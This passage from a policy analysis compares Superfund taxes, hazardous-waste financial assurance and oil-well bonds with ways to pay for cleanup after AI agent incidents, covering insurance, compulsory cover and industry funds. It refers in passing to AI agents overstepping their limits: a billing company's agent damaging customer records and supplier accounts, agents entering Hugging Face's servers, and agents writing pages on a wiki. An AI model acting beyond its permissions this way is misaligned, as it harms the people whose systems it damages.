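Congress restored the chemical tax from July 2022, at double the old rates, and the petroleum tax from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. EPA can now spend the receipts without waiting for an annual appropriation, but they have been hard to predict. E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reports that the chemical tax brought in $472.8 million in the 2024 financial year, though EPA had expected almost $1.7 billion. The two taxes together raised about $1.61 billion in 2025.

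Congress then cut Superfund's ordinary appropriation from $537.7 million to $282.8 million for 2026, and EPA planned to use the tax receipts for cleanup work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). So the new taxes have partly replaced that funding. The chemical tax is due to expire again at the end of 2031.

Politicians have argued since 1995 about whether the taxes are fair. Supporters see them as necessary insurance in case polluters go bankrupt. Opponents say that many of the companies paying them never contaminated anything, and that enforcement already makes the real polluters pay for most sites. The petroleum tax is the oddest of the three because CERCLA cleanups generally exclude petroleum spills.

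### Money set aside in advance

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a hazardous-waste law, requires owners of waste facilities to prove, while the facilities are still operating, that they can pay to close them safely. Regulators call this financial assurance. EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* lists the accepted forms, which owners can combine.

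| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | The owner pays in over a set period | The owner may fail before the fund is full |
| Surety bond | A surety company pays or does the work if the owner doesn't | The owner must pay for it every year |
| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay up to the estimated cost | It uses up the owner's credit |
| Insurance | An insurer covers at least the estimated cost | The insurer can cancel if the owner stops paying premiums |
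| Financial test | The owner shows that it is large and solvent, for example with a net worth of at least six times the cost | Nobody sets any money aside |
| Corporate guarantee | A parent or related company that passes the test promises to pay | The whole group may fail together |

The amount comes from a written estimate. The federal rule, eCFR's *Cost estimate for closure*, requires the owner to assume that it will hire an unrelated contractor, because its own staff won't be there if it goes bankrupt. The owner must also assume that the site will close at the point in its working life when closure costs the most. It can't subtract what it might earn by selling equipment or land, and it must adjust the estimate for inflation every year. Separately, the owner needs cover for accidents that hurt other people, with at least $1 million for each sudden accident and $3 million for each slow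 leak from a landfill or similar site.

The financial test and the corporate guarantee are cheap because a healthy company can keep using the money in its business, but they fail if the company goes bankrupt. Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of mine restoration backed only by their own promises. They eventually replaced those promises with bonds from outside firms, but for months regulators held guarantees from bankrupt companies.

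### When the amounts are too low

Oil and gas companies that drill on federal land must post a bond against the cost of plugging their wells. GAO (2019) found that the bonds held by the Bureau of Land Management averaged $2,207 a well in 2008 and $2,122 in 2018. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, puts the average cost of restoring a well site at $71,000, so the bonds covered about 3% of it. Between July 2017 and April 2019 the bureau identified 89 wells that it would have to clean up because the operators' bonds were too small.

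In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000, and the minimum for all of a company's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. At $71,000 a well, even the higher amounts would pay to plug only two wells on a lease or seven in a state. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration proposed returning to the old minimums, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers* (2026). Under that proposal, a company with 100 wells in a state could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, or $250 a well. Small producers had complained that the 2024 bonds would push them off federal land. That would hurt them, but a producer that can't afford a bond for plugging its wells probably can't afford to plug them either.

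The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) estimates that the United States has just under 118,000 documented orphan wells, which have no responsible owner and still need plugging. At $71,000 each, plugging them would cost more than $8 billion. In 2021, Congress gave the Interior Department money to deal with them (Department of the Interior, *Orphaned Wells Program FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2025).

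Texas may have to plug more wells. It had 156,664 inactive wells in March 2026, according to IEEFA, an energy research group. The legislature had recently added a one-time $100 million for plugging, or about $640 per inactive well. Most of these wells still have an owner, so the state won't have to plug them all.

The Interior Department holds about $3.5 billion in bonds against possible offshore oil and gas removal costs of $40–70 billion, according to an Oil & Gas Journal report on another GAO review. Taxpayers are unlikely to have to cover the whole difference, because many of the companies are large and earlier owners of a lease can also be liable.

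Some industries have no federal requirement of this kind. CERCLA directed EPA in 1980 to write financial assurance rules for the kinds of facility most likely to contaminate land, but EPA did very little until environmental groups went to court. In January 2017 it proposed a rule for hard-rock mines, which extract metals such as gold and copper. That December, under a new administration, it decided not to issue the rule. EPA argued that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules had already reduced the risk. It had also estimated that the rule would cost the industry far more each year than it would save the government in cleanup spending. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

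EPA's concern about duplication was reasonable, since states and federal land agencies already require mines to post bonds. But the history of the well bonds is a reason to check how large the mine bonds are before relying on them.

### Pricing an agent's cleanup

The same method works for a routine AI incident. The billing company from the earlier sections could estimate what an outside contractor would charge to clean up after its agent. The prices here are assumptions.

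| Work | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and restore a customer record | 400 | $15 | $6,000 |
| Contact a customer and correct the email | 120 | $25 | $3,000 |
| Trace and recover a refund | 60 | $40 | $2,400 |
| Settle a change with the supplier | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Total | 600 | | $21,400 |

The 20 supplier changes account for about 3% of the actions but nearly half of the cost. A company that wanted to set aside less money would start by limiting what its agent could do in other people's systems.

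Borrowing EPA's rules would raise the estimate, because the company would have to assume that it stopped the agent at the most expensive moment, after the longest run that nobody noticed. If staff check the agent's work once a day, that run would last 24 hours instead of the actual six, and the cost at the same rate would be $85,600. The company couldn't subtract the refunds it hoped to get, just as a landfill owner can't subtract the resale value of its trucks. The estimate also covers only repair work, so goods the supplier had already shipped would cost extra.

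A bond of this size is affordable. If a surety charged 2% a year, the company would pay about $1,700 a year. Many deployers could pass a financial test instead of buying a bond, although last year's accounts are weak evidence that a company can pay now.

This method doesn't suit rare, large incidents because nobody can list the repairs in advance. A landfill has a known size and a written closure plan, but OpenAI did not plan for its agents to enter Hugging Face, so no estimate made in June would have included the cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's servers.

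Past experience also helps insurers very little. By the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to a sample of restored records, an insurer that had seen 20 years without a $1 billion incident could be confident only that the yearly chance of one was below about 15%. The fair price for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $150 million a year. And the agents of 20 years ago would be a poor guide to the current ones.

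Large losses may also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $20 million in a year. If all 1,000 deployers use the same model and a single fault in it causes every loss, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer must pay $1 billion one year in a hundred.

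### What insurers were offering in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses involving it. Insurers have begun to exclude such losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy to remove coverage for injury and property damage connected with generative AI.

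Standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as property, so a company whose agent damaged someone's records would usually need cyber or professional liability cover. Insurers are starting to add AI exclusions to those policies too. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

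An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an error by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. The largest developers were also struggling to find enough cover. In October 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources disputed that figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

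Specialist insurers are filling some of the gap. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies for AI errors through the Lloyd's market in London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that opened the same year, tests agents against its own safety standard and offers up to $50 million of cover. In the earlier example, that much cover would be more than enough to make the small developer's $1 million improvement worthwhile, provided the premium dropped when the developer made it.

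Even a good liability insurance policy protects the company that buys it, so the owner of a damaged system has to prove a claim against that company before the insurer pays. A surety bond suits a cleanup duty better because the regulator can call on it when the company fails to do the work.

### Requiring cover

If small developers won't buy enough cover voluntarily, a law could require it. Shavell's 2005 paper explains when that helps. Without insurance, someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000, so they think harder about whether to take the risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save them $100 without the insurance and $500 with it.

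Requiring insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly. If it can't, every customer pays the same premium and has less reason to be careful than before being insured. Shavell found that requiring a minimum level of assets may be better in that case.

Insurers can fairly easily check whether backups are out of an AI agent's reach, whether a person approves refunds, and whether there is a log the agent can't edit. They would have much more trouble judging whether a developer trained its model carefully. So compulsory insurance makes more sense for deployers than for developers.

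The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous systems, and higher damages when a small incident shows that a much larger one could have happened. The developer would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still has the money. This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but juries would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen.

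*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes some proposals that would cap the damages a developer could owe if it passed an outside audit. A $10 million cap would give a rich developer the same weak incentive as a developer with only $10 million in assets. Lawmakers who want the audits could limit the cap to claims from customers, who chose to use the agent, and leave outsiders' claims uncapped.

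### An industry fund for AI

Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also discusses funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. A similar US fund for vaccine injuries has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. With a fund for AI agents, victims would need to show only that an agent had harmed them in one of the covered ways. He admits there are too few data to set contributions, and suggests starting with a narrow area, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents.

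The closest model for cleanup is another of his examples, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. It pays promptly when the company that spilled the oil can't or won't, then pursues the company for the money. An AI fund that worked this way could have paid DseWiki's moderator for the tens of hours he spent deleting pages, even before anyone knew whose agents had written them. It would need a low minimum claim and a short form, because he wouldn't have hired a lawyer to recover a few hundred euros.

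Nuclear power offers a way to pay for disasters that insurers can't price. American reactor operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million a reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. No one has to set a premium for this second layer, because operators pay into it only after an accident. The arrangement also gives each operator a strong interest in how safely the others run their plants.

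There are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors. Ten developers contributing $100 million each would raise $1 billion, and an accident that used it all might also ruin the companies that owed the money. The AI researcher Cristian Trout has therefore proposed that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge them fees based on their risk, estimated by surveying experts.

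Companies may take less care if other people pay for their mistakes through a shared fund. Haykel adds that if joining is voluntary, the safest developers will stay out to avoid subsidising the rest. Compulsory membership prevents this but does not remove the incentive to take less care.

A fund makes companies less careful if it doesn't recover its money from them. In the earlier example, suppose the fund pays the full $100 million and recovers none of it from the small developer. The developer then saves nothing by making its $1 million improvement. If the fund instead takes everything the developer has, the improvement is worth $0.3 million to the developer, as it would be with no fund. So a fund that pursues companies to bankruptcy leaves them as careful as liability alone would, and the victims get paid.

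The small developer would need a further incentive to make the improvement, such as $23.3 million of compulsory insurance, priced according to its precautions, on top of its $10 million in assets. A levy that varied with a company's record could provide part of that incentive. The Superfund taxes don't, because a chemical company pays the same amount per ton whether it spills any or not.

### Small developers and open-weight models

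Compulsory insurance would keep some useful small companies out of the market. Shavell gives the example of someone who would gain more than $10,000 from an activity that does $10,000 of expected harm. They should go ahead, but they can't pay for full cover if they have less than $10,000. He points out that the gain may come only after the activity starts, as it normally does for a start-up. Letting new companies pay their premiums monthly out of revenue would help.

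Tying the requirement to what an agent is allowed to do would help more than tying it to company size. A start-up whose agent only reads documents has very little to clean up and could be exempt. If the agent can send money or change other companies' records, the deployer would need cover in proportion to the most damage the agent could do in a day. Large companies would probably still find this easier than small ones, and incumbents may support such rules partly for that reason.

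Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Their developer may earn nothing from a copy, can't see what people do with it, and can't switch it off. An insurer would have to price the behaviour of thousands of strangers, and Shavell expects compulsory insurance to work badly in that situation. Requiring these developers to buy insurance could end open release by everyone except the richest companies. Requiring deployers to buy it instead would avoid this. Companies that rent out open-weight models on their own servers could check that their customers are insured.

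That leaves people who run a downloaded model at home, ignore the rules, and can't be found or have no money. Only a common fund can pay for the damage they do. The AI equivalent of a tax on barrels of oil might be a small charge on rented computing or on sales of AI services. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, enough for about 4,700 cleanups the size of the billing company's. Most of the customers paying it would never have run a harmful agent, and they would make the same complaint that businesses made about the Superfund taxes, though it would be easier to dismiss because the charge is so small.
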